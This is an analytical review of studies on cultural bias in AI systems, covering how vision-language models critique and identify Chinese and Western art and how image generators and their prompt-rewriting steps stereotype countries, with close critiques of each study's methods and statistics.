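The test itself may favour Western art. *VULCA-Bench* (2026), which describes the dataset, required each expert critique to cover at least 70% of its tradition's dimensions. That is 21 dimensions for a Chinese painting and 18 for a Western one, so a model had more to match when it wrote about Chinese art. The Western list also emphasises formal analysis, such as perspective and the handling of light and shade, while the Chinese list includes more philosophical aesthetics. If models are generally better at describing form, they will do better on Western art.

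### Could the judge have produced the gap?

Claude Opus 4.5 graded every critique, including its own, so a bias in this one model could affect the whole result. To create the gap in grades between Western and Chinese art, Claude would have to be stricter with critiques of Chinese art. The eight models that Yu and colleagues considered as judges gave average grades from 3.42 to 4.52, but a judge that is equally strict with every critique leaves the gap unchanged.

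*On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (2026), which uses AI models to judge computer-generated art, warns that such judges may favour motifs that are common online and fail to recognise less documented traditions. But bias could also raise the scores for interpretations of Chinese art and hide part of a real gap, because a judge unfamiliar with Chinese painting might miss a wrong date or a misread symbol.

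To test whether Claude was a biased judge, Yu and colleagues removed the culture label from 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and had Claude grade them again. The gap in scores grew from 0.54 to 0.61 points. They conclude that the judge was not biased, but the test rules out only an effect of the label. Claude could still infer a painting's origin from a critique that mentions the Ming dynasty, or from the expert's text beside it.

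The adjustment to human grades couldn't have removed such a bias either, because it uses the same formula for every tradition. Suppose experts would give a Chinese and a Western critique 3.8 each, but Claude gives the Chinese one 3.5 and the Western one 3.8. The formula's only inputs are Claude's two scores, so it can't correct for the Chinese score being too low.

One of Yu and colleagues' three reasons for choosing Claude as the judge was that it showed the cultural gap in a consistent direction. This is a problem because the gap is a main finding. They acknowledge that the judges' scales differed too much for a second judge to confirm the result. Comparing human scores would have been a simpler check, since experts had graded 99 critiques of Chinese art and 97 of Western art. If the experts' averages showed the same gap, Claude's bias would be very unlikely to be the cause, but the researchers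 don't report those averages.

The AI judge could have produced some of the gap, and the study does not rule out that it produced most of it. It is less likely to have produced all of it, because Ananthram and colleagues also found a Western advantage in 2024 using questions with fixed answers. More than 90% of the models they tested did better on Western than on East Asian material, including photographs of household objects and questions about everyday scenes.

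### Tests on Chinese art alone

Two other studies from 2026 examine Chinese art in more depth. *CARTBENCH* sets four tasks using works from the Palace Museum in Beijing.

The largest task has 14,421 questions about 1,589 works, nearly all multiple-choice or true-or-false. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 84% correctly and GPT-5-mini 79%. Both did much worse when they had to infer a work's period from its style, scoring 56% and 46%, so a model can evidently recognise a crane or a hanging scroll without being able to date the work.

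In the second task, models wrote an appreciation of each of 86 works under four set headings. The score combines several measures of similarity to an expert's text. Human writers averaged 0.698, and the best model scored 0.261. This gap probably exaggerates how much worse the models were, because a model could write a good appreciation in different words from the expert's. The human texts share a surprising amount of exact wording with the expert texts, perhaps because the writers learned the same conventional phrases.

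The last two tasks are very small. Experts read the models' new interpretations of 25 famous works and rejected 12% to 29% of the interpretations as implausible, depending on the model. Wrong dynasties and misread content were the most common reasons. The models also had to tell an original painting from an imitation in ten pairs. The best model got six right, while guessing would average five.

In *HanMoVLM*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade Chinese paintings from 0 to 5. They based the correct grades for real paintings on auction valuations, giving 5 to the top tenth, 4 to the next half and 3 to the rest. Gemini 3 Pro graded the dataset's computer-generated paintings from 0 to 3, with human review. On 600 test pictures, GPT-5.1 gave the correct grade 18% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Gemini 3 Pro was correct 34% of the time, but it had an advantage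 because it had supplied some of the answers.

Telling the models how an expert would proceed, from theme to brushwork to overall mood, improved GPT-5.1 by less than one percentage point and Gemini 3 Pro by three. Training helped far more. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 13,000 paintings with explanations in an expert's style, it went from 19% to 47%. Training can therefore reduce the weakness, at least for judging what the art market values. Auction prices also reflect fame, condition and fashion, so a model could learn to predict them without understanding a painting any better.

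Neither study includes Western art, so the results show how far models fall short of experts on Chinese art, but not whether models treat Chinese and Western art unequally. A model that can't date a Qing vase from its style might be no better at dating a Meissen one.

### Where does an object come from?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pothen*, compared regions and did not find a Western advantage. They showed nine models photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. Each model had to give the object's title, culture, period, place of origin and maker from the picture alone. A DeepSeek model checked the answers against the museums' records, and its judgments matched those of human checkers on about 88% of them.

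Depending on the model, all five answers were right for only 2.1% to 7.9% of the objects. The regional results, averaged over the nine models, were as follows:

| Region | Average for the five answers | Culture right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 58.4% | 72.3% | 12.1% |
| Ancient Mediterranean | 43.9% | 60.2% | 5.1% |
| Europe | 41.1% | 55.5% | 3.6% |
| Americas | 36.5% | 38.1% | 4.9% |

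Every model had a higher average score for East Asian objects than for European ones. The scoring explains part of this difference. Where a museum lists the maker as unknown, a model gets credit for answering "unknown", which requires no knowledge of the object. The East Asian group also lacks sculpture. But neither point explains why models so often identified the culture of East Asian ceramics, paintings and metalwork correctly.

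The low figures for the Americas largely reflect objects made in the United States in European or Asian styles. GPT-4.1-mini identified a butter dish from the Union Porcelain Works, an American company, as European, while Qwen-VL-Max identified it as Japanese and Pixtral-12B as Chinese. These models seem to judge origin by appearance, which works well for a Japanese scroll but badly for American porcelain.

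The result limits what one can conclude from the critique study, because models aren't worse with non-Western art in every respect. They can be very good at identifying the culture of a Chinese painting and still write little of substance about it, which might make them more likely to explain the painting by its culture.

### The language of the question and of the training text

In 2024, Ananthram and colleagues tested whether models take a more Chinese view of a picture when asked about it in Chinese. They divided each model's performance on Western material by its performance on East Asian material, so a result of 1 means equal performance and 2 means the model did twice as well on Western material. Asking in Chinese reduced the Western advantage in only 15 of 30 tests of existing models.

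The researchers' own models help explain why. The table gives the same ratio for predicting viewers' reactions to paintings, counting English speakers as Western and Chinese speakers as East Asian. Both language models were trained on about the same amount of text.

| Language model | Question in English | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (mostly English) | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| Baichuan 2 (English and Chinese) | 1.98 | 1.16 |

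Asking in Chinese reduced the imbalance in both models and nearly removed it in the one trained on a lot of Chinese text. The Llama model also wrote fluent Chinese, but the researchers found that the words closest to its internal states were English. A museum that only translates its questions may therefore get the same associations in another language.

These are old models, and newer work fits the finding without really testing it. In *CARTBENCH*, Qwen3-VL-235B, which is strong in both Chinese and English, beat GPT-5-mini by 4.5 percentage points overall and by 10 on questions about period. But the two models differ in much more than language, and GPT-5-mini is one of OpenAI's smaller models. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares Japanese and English models on several thousand photographs. It reports that the Japanese models focus more on the whole scene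 and the English models more on the main object, a difference psychologists have also found in people. If that carries over to paintings, language could affect what a description includes even when the model's knowledge is the same. None of this work tests whether models describe a Nigerian painting in less ethnic or political terms when they use another language.

### Weaker knowledge and reductive reading

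A low score for non-Western art is evidence that a model knows less about the art, not that it reads the art as ethnic or political. In one of the failures that Yu and colleagues print, a model wrote of *Farewell at Jingjiang*, by the Ming painter Shen Zhou, that the "composition is reasonable, brushwork is exquisite". The critique scored 2.45 because it could describe almost any ink painting. Such empty praise of form is nearly the opposite of what the interpretive asymmetry predicts for a Chinese work. A critique of *Springtime*, by the Scottish painter E. A. Hornel, had a similar fault and scored 3.35. It discussed colour and balance but left out the Glasgow School, to which Hornel belonged.

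A reductive critique could also score well. In their dataset, Yu and colleagues list "Korean identity" among the deepest-level points for Korean art. The Western list has no "Western identity" at that level, only ideals, emotion, influence from other cultures and artistic value. A model that explained every Korean landscape as an expression of Koreanness would therefore match one of the dimensions, while explaining Dutch landscapes as expressions of Dutchness would match none.

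In 1751, Jeong Seon painted Mount Inwang in Seoul after rain. A model that called the work a Chinese painting of an imaginary mountain would be factually wrong but not reductive. Another model might get the artist, date and brushwork right and then write that the picture is about being Korean. Under the test of equal treatment, that reading is reductive if the model would not interpret a comparable Western work the same way given the same justification. The reading has some justification here, because Jeong Seon is famous for painting real Korean places when many painters followed Chinese examples.

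The two faults may still have a common cause. In *Polytropos*, an image generator redrew museum objects from written descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a describer who knows only an object's type fills the gaps with typical details. One model described a 1649 Japanese votive painting of a lion as a "protective creature in East Asian tradition" and gave less attention to how the inscription relates to the image. Another interpreted a print of goldfish in a glass bottle as a possible sign of Western influence on Japanese printmaking.

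Their regional figures come closest to testing the ethnic half. The table shows how often another model recognised an object's culture from the photograph and from the redrawn picture.

| Region | Photograph | Redrawn from a model's description | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 25.0% | 32.8% | +7.8 |
| East Asia | 80.0% | 86.4% | +6.4 |
| Ancient Mediterranean | 56.0% | 61.2% | +5.2 |
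| Europe | 54.5% | 52.7% | −1.8 |

East Asian objects became more typical of their culture and European objects slightly less, as the ethnic half of the claim would predict. But Greek and Roman objects also became more typical, and so did American ones, nearly all of which the museums label simply "American". The pattern looks more like a split between Europe and everything else, including other parts of the West. The changes are also small, about five of 75 East Asian objects and about two of 99 European ones, and the experiment did not examine politics.

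### A comparison of vocabulary

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the words that models use to interpret Western and non-Western art. *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025) analyses what three models wrote about emotion in 38 artworks, only one of which is non-Western. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026) covers 1,500 objects from the Metropolitan Museum, but it leaves non-Western categories to future research and uses matching models, which don't generate text. Boisnard's scores also come from matching models. None of the tests of text-generating models described above has a category for sub-Saharan African art, the subject of his best-known claim.

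Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run:

1. Choose 100 paintings each by Nigerian, Japanese, Irish and Dutch artists, matched for date and subject and about equally well documented. Ireland and Japan help to separate a colonial pattern from a Western/non-Western one.
2. Ask several current models "What is this painting about?" and repeat the question in other words and languages. Show the picture alone first, and then with the artist's name and the title. If ethnic readings appear only with the name, the model is responding to the label.
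3. Replace all names of people and places in the answers with neutral placeholders, so that the people who code them can't easily tell where a painting comes from.
4. Have two people record whether each answer explains the work by form, the artist's life, ethnic or national identity, politics, or a general human theme. An answer can have more than one.
5. Have the same people code what specialists and the artists themselves have written about the paintings.

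For the fourth step, *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme from the study of material culture that separates an object's visual properties from its uses, symbols and ethnic markers. Counting words would not be enough, because "Nigerian" appears both in "a Nigerian painter" and in "a celebration of Nigerian identity".

The fifth step is there because some differences are justified. Suppose a model gives a political reading to 40% of the Nigerian paintings and 15% of the Dutch ones, and the specialists do so for 30% and 10%. The unexplained part of the gap is

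(40 − 15) − (30 − 10) = 5 percentage points

With 100 paintings in each group, the model's 25-point gap has a standard error of about six points. The study could show that the model reads Nigerian paintings politically more often, but it would need many more works to show that the model does this more than the specialists do. If the specialists have the same habit, as Price and Araeen thought many did, a model that copied them exactly would show no excess over them. The artists' own statements offer a partial check on this, so the researcher should report them separately.

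## How image generators depict countries and cultures

Generated images are only indirect evidence of how differently AI models interpret Western and non-Western art. But a picture of "a festival in Egypt" has to contain something Egyptian, and researchers can count how often that is a costume, a temple or a flag.

### Costumes and flags in twelve countries

For *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) asked three image generators (OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Google's NanoBanana) to depict eleven subjects, such as women, students, cuisine and festivals, in each of twelve countries. This produced 396 images. Every prompt paired a subject with a country, as in "women in China", so the study could compare countries with one another but not with a prompt that named no country.

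Four vision-language models coded the images, and two human experts checked 67 images that the models had coded differently. The coders counted cultural symbols, such as traditional clothes, temples, churches and lanterns, and political symbols, such as flags, government buildings and portraits of leaders.

| Country | Cultural symbols per image | Political symbols per image | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
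| United States | 1.92 | 1.79 | +0.170 |
| Australia | 2.00 | 0.33 | −0.241 |
| Brazil | 3.08 | 0.33 | −0.378 |
| United Kingdom | 3.17 | 1.17 | +0.024 |
| South Korea | 3.43 | 0.20 | −0.484 |
| Germany | 3.55 | 0.19 | −0.488 |
| France | 3.73 | 0.31 | −0.437 |
| Russia | 3.89 | 0.51 | −0.448 |
| China | 4.21 | 0.09 | −0.557 |
| India | 4.34 | 0.12 | −0.566 |
| Japan | 4.54 | 0.06 | −0.580 |
| Egypt | 4.67 | 0.09 | −0.637 |

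The seven countries that Zhao and Liu class as non-Western, which include Brazil and Russia, averaged 4.02 cultural symbols per image, and the five Western ones averaged 2.87. This supports the ethnic half of the asymmetry, although Brazil had fewer cultural symbols than Britain, and South Korea had fewer than Germany or France. Political symbols averaged 0.20 per image for non-Western countries and 0.76 for Western ones, which contradicts the political half.

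The index in the last column combines the two counts with three ratings. P and C are the numbers of political and cultural symbols in an image. F is the prominence of a flag, from 0 to 4. S is 1 if anything in the image represents state power and 0 otherwise. M is how modern the scene looks, from 1 to 5.

political part = 0.4 × F/4 + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × P/(highest P)

cultural part = 0.4 × C/(highest C) + 0.3 × (1 − M/5) + 0.3 × (1 − F/4)

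index = political part − cultural part

For the United States, the index is 0.447 − 0.277 = 0.170. Zhao and Liu call it the Visual Orientalism Index, after Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), a book about how Western writers presented "the Orient" as the West's exotic opposite. They take a negative value to mean that a country's culture is exoticised more than its statehood is shown.

A neutral picture would score below zero on this index, however. A picture of a modern office with no flag or other symbols would get 0 for the political part and 0.3 for the cultural part, because the missing flag counts as exotic, so its index would be −0.3. Zhao and Liu list Australia among the exoticised countries, although its index of −0.241 is higher than that and its pictures had hardly more cultural symbols than American ones. One flag at the centre of a picture raises the index by at least 1.0, on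 a scale that runs from about −1 to +1, so the separate counts of symbols are more informative.

### Two meanings of "political"

Boisnard's test labelled the political end of its axis "political engaged", which suggests a work that takes a side. Zhao and Liu instead count signs of the state. By their rules, an official portrait of a president between two flags is very political, while a mural about police violence may not be political at all. They also count slogans, so the two meanings overlap a little. Still, a generator could leave flags out of its pictures of Nigeria while another model described Nigerian paintings as protest. Zhao and Liu's result reverses the political half of Boisnard's finding only if "political" means statehood.

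The coding rules also affect which countries look political. Big Ben counts as a political symbol and the Eiffel Tower as a cultural one. Coders counted every flag separately, so a picture of a person in front of the White House with fifteen flags counted as 16 political symbols. Western festival pictures had 3.13 political symbols on average, compared with 0.18 for non-Western festivals. By those figures, festivals, one of eleven subjects, supplied more than a third of all the political symbols in the Western pictures. A few parade pictures with many flags could account for much of that share.

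The American flags could also be a stereotype. In 2023 the news site Rest of World had Midjourney make 100 pictures of "an American person", and all 100 contained a flag. The same experiment, which Longreads' *How AI Reduces the World to Stereotypes* (2023) summarises, produced Mexican men in sombreros. Perhaps the flag, like the sombrero, simply marks where the person comes from. If so, the generators are stereotyping both countries, whereas Zhao and Liu suggest that they grant political dignity to one and deny it to the other.

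### Do the figures hold up?

The gap in cultural symbols is statistically significant. Zhao and Liu averaged the images for each country and compared the twelve averages with a t-test, which compares the gap between two groups with the variation within them. They report t(10) = −2.76 and p = 0.020, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. The country figures in the table give the same result. The evidence for a gap in political symbols is weaker, with p = 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

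Some of the other statistics contain errors. For the cultural part of the index, Zhao and Liu report t(10) = −2.05 and p = 0.018, but that t value gives a p of about 0.07. The effect size they report, 1.65, would give t = −2.82 and p = 0.018, so the t value is probably the mistake. Recalculating from their country figures gives a t of about −3.3, so the difference seems to exist despite the error. The combined index has the same kind of mismatch.

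The festival results have a more serious fault. Twelve countries and three generators make 36 festival images, so a t-test on them has 34 degrees of freedom. Zhao and Liu report 142, which would fit 144 cases, the total if each of the four coding models' answers is counted as a separate image. Counting repeated judgments of one image as separate images makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With 36 cases and an effect of the same size, the t value for cultural symbols would fall from 6.7 to about 3.3. That would still be convincing if the images were independent, but images of the same country's festivals, such as the three of Egypt, are not fully independent.

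Zhao and Liu's explanation of why the generators differ is also doubtful. They rank GPT-Image-1 as the least biased because its average effect size was 1.08, compared with 1.27 for NanoBanana and 1.54 for Midjourney, and they credit this to OpenAI's efforts. But on a simpler index, (P − C)/(P + C + 1), GPT-Image-1 had the largest gap between Western and non-Western countries. They also describe NanoBanana as an open-source model trained on more diverse data, whereas *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* identifies it as a commercial Google product.

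Zhao and Liu mainly conclude that "English-language centrism" has replaced the old division between West and East. The United States and Britain averaged 1.48 political symbols per image and the other ten countries 0.22, with t(10) = 8.33. But Zhao and Liu decided to test these two countries against the rest only after seeing that they stood out in the results. There are 66 ways to pick two countries out of twelve, and picking the top two gives the largest possible gap. The p-value is valid only if they chose the groups in advance. They say the analysis was exploratory, but they base the paper's title and argument on it.

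Two countries are also weak evidence for a claim about a language. Australians speak English too, but images of Australia averaged 0.33 political symbols, the same as Brazil. Zhao and Liu suggest that Australia's remote location outweighs its language, which keeps their theory consistent with the data only by adding a second cause for one country.

The United States and Britain account for most of the political gap. Without them, Western countries average 0.28 political symbols, close to the non-Western average of 0.20. The remaining Western countries still average far fewer cultural symbols than non-Western ones, 3.09 compared with 4.02, though Australia accounts for much of that difference. The cultural gap is therefore closer to a real difference between Western and non-Western countries, with exceptions.

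### What happens to a request before the picture

Zhao and Liu treated each generator as a single system, but in services with prompt revision, the costumes may come from the language model that rewrites the request. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, using three services that let researchers see the rewritten text: OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5, and Google's Imagen 4.

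The researchers wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room", and submitted each one once without a country and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place. For Italy, for example, they translated the prompt into Italian and added "in Italy". This produced 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Native speakers checked the translations.

The rewritten prompts can include comically stereotypical details. DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree to "an opposition politician in Australia", and put the pyramids behind a person doing sports in Egypt. GPT-Image's rewriting model added a street of snow-dusted buildings to a prompt for a Finnish lawyer.

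The first measure is markedness, here the distance between what the rewriting model produces with and without a country:

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

where e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten prompt without a country and e₁ the embedding of the rewritten prompt with one. The United States was the least marked place in all three systems, with averages from 0.21 to 0.31. Britain came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, was the most marked, at up to 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind.

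A high score is not necessarily a fault, as Urman and colleagues say, because a kitchen in Morocco should look different from one in Ohio. Language and translation may also account for some of Finland's extra distance, because its prompts were in Finnish, while those for the United States were in English, like the baseline.

The second measure, flattening, is about whether the same few words turn up whatever the prompt was about:

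flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the words added for a place that are distinctive, meaning common for that place and rare for the others. Spread is the share of the place's prompts that received at least one of its ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the words added for a country are distinctive and 90% of its prompts received at least one of the top ten, its flattening is the average of the two, (0.20 + 0.90)/2 = 0.55.

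Switzerland and the Nordic countries had the highest scores. Only 15–22% of the words added for them were distinctive, but 77–96% of the prompts got at least one of the top ten, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest scores.

This ranking depends partly on the formula. Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, and that they chose the ordinary average to penalise places that are high on one and low on the other. The geometric mean penalises that imbalance, but the ordinary average does not. A country with values of 0.20 and 0.90 ranks above one with 0.40 and 0.60 on the ordinary average, by 0.55 to 0.50, but below it on the geometric mean, by 0.42 to 0.49. Switzerland and Finland have this kind of unbalanced profile, so they might not top the list if the geometric mean were used, though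 they would still have snow in nearly every prompt.

The distinctive words are recognisable clichés. Egypt got pyramids and sphinxes, Mexico got sombreros and mariachi bands, and Saudi Arabia got deserts. The American list included picket fences, baseball and an eagle, and the British list included double-decker buses, telephone boxes and the Union Jack. Both countries were caricatured despite being close to the default, though the clichés affected fewer of the American prompts.

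### Does the rewriting cause the stereotypes?

Urman and colleagues tested whether stereotypes in generated pictures come from the rewritten prompt or would appear without it. They ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. They gave SDXL and Flux, two freely available generators with no rewriting step, both the original prompts and the versions from GPT-Image's rewriting model, and kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model then described the pictures, and the researchers counted the words in its descriptions.

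| Country | Generator | Word in the description | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Flux | "union" | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | SDXL | "union" | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| Australia | Flux | "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| United States | Flux | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India | Flux | "kurta" | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| India | SDXL | "unpaved" | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Since only the prompt changed, the rewriting must have caused these differences. "Union" almost certainly comes from "Union Jack", because "jack" rose by nearly the same amount. The rewriting model seems to have added flags to British scenes as decoration, along with the buses and the rain, which is another reason to doubt that flags show political standing. Some of the British flags that Zhao and Liu counted could have the same origin, if their generators rewrote the prompts in a similar way.

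India is a partial exception. Both generators produced Indian stereotypes in response to the original prompts, and the descriptions mentioned bindis, dhotis and curry, or unpaved streets and bare feet. Rewriting the prompts mostly replaced these with other stereotypes, such as marigolds, rickshaws and the Taj Mahal. For the United States, by contrast, the original prompts produced no culturally distinctive words.

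The experiment is good evidence that rewriting adds stereotypes, but weaker evidence that it adds more of them to images of non-Western countries. It used only English prompts and covered four places, of which only India was non-Western. India's markedness rose the least in both generators. In Flux, the United States had the largest typical rise, 0.084. On these results, most of the unequal treatment of India was already in the image models, and rewriting added more stereotypes to images of Britain and the United States than to images of India.

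The other main limit is that all the rewritten prompts came from one small language model. The flattening scores for this experiment are also unreliable. Each score is an average of two shares, so it can't exceed 1, but some of the reported values do, one as high as 1.29. The word counts don't depend on those scores.

Urman and colleagues later added a smaller test on Switzerland. They compared images from prompts in German, French or Italian, from English prompts with "in Switzerland", and from rewritten versions of those English prompts. Rewriting introduced lederhosen and fondue, while changing only the language introduced words with no obvious national association, such as "billboard". This suggests that the effect isn't confined to English-speaking countries, but the test adds only one European country.

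The language of a prompt can itself affect the picture. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, compared pictures from prompts in different languages. Finnish prompts often led to snowy forests, and trees appeared in more than 68% of the pictures one version of Stable Diffusion produced for them. Even for the model least affected by language, over 16% of the descriptions for Hindi prompts mentioned a saree.

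Safety filters also block political prompts about some countries more often than others. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of prompts about politics in China, 66% for Taiwan and 50% for Russia, but under 17% for English-speaking places. These refusals also make non-Western countries look less political, and they have little to do with what any model learned from captions. The problem may be temporary, since Imagen 4 refused none of the prompts and GPT-Image-1.5 refused no more than a fifth in any category.

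### Where to intervene

If the koala comes from the rewritten prompt, retraining the image model won't remove it, because a model that follows instructions well will draw what is in the prompt. The company can instead change the instructions it gives to the rewriting model, which is much cheaper than building a new generator. For example, it could tell the model to add local details only when the request is about them. The model would then still add chalets to a Swiss mountain village but not to a Swiss tax office.

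Switching off prompt rewriting would solve only part of the problem. Across the three services, between 33% and 46% of the words that distinguished one place's pictures from another's were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts, so more than half came from somewhere else. In pictures of India, switching off the rewriting would remove some of the marigolds but bring back the unpaved streets. A company would also need to work on the image model and its training data.

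Rewriting prompts can also help. When the researchers asked DALL-E 3 for "a family", it rewrote the request as a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and children of several ethnicities. Without such additions, the generator might produce its default person, who was nearly always white in the tests in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*. Removing every addition about origin would therefore replace one bias with another in some cases.

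A simpler step is to show users the rewritten prompt and let them edit it. Most users can't see it now because the services return it only through programming interfaces. Outside researchers also need the rewritten prompts to check these systems. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's generator in their study, but around March 2026 the company stopped returning them.

### Colonial photographs and a colonial vocabulary

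None of this work shows that the stereotypes are colonial in origin. The study that comes closest examines captions rather than generated pictures. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) used Midjourney's image-description function to caption 100 photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions in which Europeans and Americans displayed colonised people, mostly between the 1880s and the 1930s. Sixty of the photographs showed people from Africa.

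The researchers generated 20 captions for each photograph and looked for five kinds of harm, which could overlap.

| Harm | Share of 2,000 captions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | 54.5% | Taking Kanak people from the Pacific for Africans |
| Essentialism | 41.6% | "Tribal" or "traditional" as the main description |
| Othering | 28.4% | "Savages", "exotic" |
| Infantilisation | 26.8% | Calling adults children |
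| Dehumanisation | 11.1% | Describing people as animals |

Some captions used nearly the same language as the exhibitions' publicity, and others described coercion as celebration. A 1958 photograph from Brussels shows white visitors holding out food to a Congolese girl behind a fence. One caption presented the scene as an example of inclusivity.

This is the only study in this group in which a system interprets pictures, and it bears on both the ethnic and political halves of the asymmetry. The frequent use of "tribal" and "traditional" fits the ethnic half. The captions count against the political half. A political reading would have been accurate, because the photographs record an exercise of colonial power, but the captions often describe a dance, a wedding or daily life.

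The percentages are weak evidence of unequal treatment, however, because the researchers had no comparison group. The 1893 world's fair in Chicago also had Irish villages, where visitors watched Irish people at work. Captions for photographs of those villages would show how much of the language depends on who is in the picture and how much on the period and setting. The categories are also broad. A caption counted as erasure if it mistook one people for another or described their clothes as jeans, so many of the errors may come from a lack of knowledge. In addition, one researcher did all the coding.

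The old vocabulary could also have entered the captions in other ways. Alenichev and colleagues chose photographs that were common online because these were probably in the model's training data, perhaps alongside their original captions. Seventeen of the pictures had legible text printed on them, which the model tried to read. For a photograph of people from Gabon, the printed and generated captions shared words such as "savages". In such a case, the model may have been copying old wording more than describing the photograph from the viewpoint of the period. The results also date from July 2024 and cover only one version of one product.

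Even with these limits, the vocabulary is hard to explain without colonial history. A model that simply had little data on Gabon would produce something vague. It would not produce text about savages unless people had written that way about such pictures before. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives an example from image generation. When the researchers asked Midjourney for doctors helping children in Africa, it drew an elephant as the doctor. The picture is a stereotype of Africa, but it is unclear whether the stereotype comes more from colonialism or from safari advertising.

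### Colonial inheritance or an English-language default?

There are two competing explanations for how image generators depict countries. One is that they inherited the way colonial powers looked at the people they ruled. The other is that they were trained mostly on English-language pages about life in rich English-speaking countries, so they depict anything far from that as a cliché.

The data behind the generators gives initial support to the second explanation. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, from three large English datasets and identified the countries they referred to. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that mentioned a place, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%. A country's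 share of the English captions was closely related to the size of its economy (a rank correlation of 0.82). More than half of the captions named no place, so the true shares could be different.

The two explanations agree about the United States and Egypt, which are therefore no help in choosing between them. They disagree about these countries:

| Country | Why it is a useful case | Result | Explanation it favours |
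|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Had colonies and was never one; far from English | More cultural symbols than India | English default |
| France | Had a large empire; not English-speaking | More cultural symbols than Brazil or South Korea | English default |
| Finland | Outside the history of overseas empire; far from English | Among the most marked and most flattened | English default |
| India | Former colony; prompts in English | Stereotyped without any rewriting, unlike the US | Colonial inheritance |
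| Brazil | Former colony; not English-speaking | Fewer cultural symbols than Britain | Neither |
| Switzerland | No colonies and never one; shares German with Germany | Among the most flattened, while Germany is among the least | Neither |

The English default explains more of these cases than colonial rule does. Finland is the clearest example, since colonial rule is an unlikely reason for the snow in a picture of a Finnish lawyer. Japan is less clear. Said wrote about how Europeans imagined the East, including places they never governed, so pictures of Japan could plausibly belong to the same tradition of exotic images. But that explanation no longer depends on colonial rule, and it doesn't account for Finland.

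India is the best counterexample to the English-default explanation. In the ablation, prompts about India, Australia, Britain and the United States were all in English, yet the pictures of India were the most marked in both generators, even before any rewriting. The language of the prompt can't be the reason. But English-language pages may contain fewer pictures of ordinary Indian life with captions by people for whom it was ordinary. That would still be an English default, but one that depends on who wrote the captions as well as the language they used.

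Distance from English and colonial history do not easily explain how the rewriting models treated Switzerland. German-speaking Switzerland and Germany share a language, so distance from English should affect them about equally, and neither was a colony. Yet the models put Alpine scenery into almost every Swiss prompt and treated Germany as close to normal. The two countries differ in how outsiders see them, and much of what people post about Switzerland comes from holidays there. Basu and colleagues found something similar for Norway. It appeared in the English captions more often than Mexico, but mostly as mountains, bridges and views, while captions about Mexico covered a wider range of themes, including the police, the state and migrants. Across countries, the number of pictures and their variety were only moderately related (a correlation of 0.54), so more data about a country does not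 guarantee broader coverage of it.

Some lack of variety is also common to all countries. *GeoDiv* (2026), which measures variety in generated pictures, found that pictures of every country varied little and mostly had quiet, empty backgrounds. A generator that repeats itself will draw every place as a cliché, although the cliché may differ from one country to another.

Colonial history may matter most for the content of the stereotypes that image generators apply to a country. It doesn't explain well how heavily they stereotype it, since they stereotype Finns and the Swiss as heavily as anyone. A Swiss chalet suggests a pleasant holiday, whereas Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew Indian cars as old and dilapidated, though the real photographs of Indian cars in its training data were much more varied. A measure that only counts distinctive words would miss this difference.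 Attributing the difference to colonial history requires caution, because poverty and colonial history overlap, and because Egypt's own tourist industry promotes the pyramids as eagerly as Switzerland's promotes the Alps.

The two explanations overlap more than they appear to in the table. English is common on the web partly because of the British Empire, and colonial rule helped make some countries richer than others. But if the effects of colonialism come through language and money, then France and Finland are disadvantaged along with India, and "colonial" is a misleading name for the divide.

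A better test would use English prompts for countries with different colonial histories. Researchers could compare Thailand, which no European power colonised, with Myanmar, which Britain ruled. The two neighbours share much of their culture, and English is foreign to most people in both. Researchers could add Nigeria and Ireland, which Britain also ruled and where English is an official language. Neither Zhao and Liu nor Urman and colleagues included Nigeria or Ireland, and the only sub-Saharan country in either study was Cameroon, with prompts in French. If generators drew Myanmar much as they drew Thailand, and Ireland much as they drew Britain, colonial rule would explain very little. If Myanmar and Nigeria both looked more "traditional" than Thailand, the colonial explanation would be more plausible.
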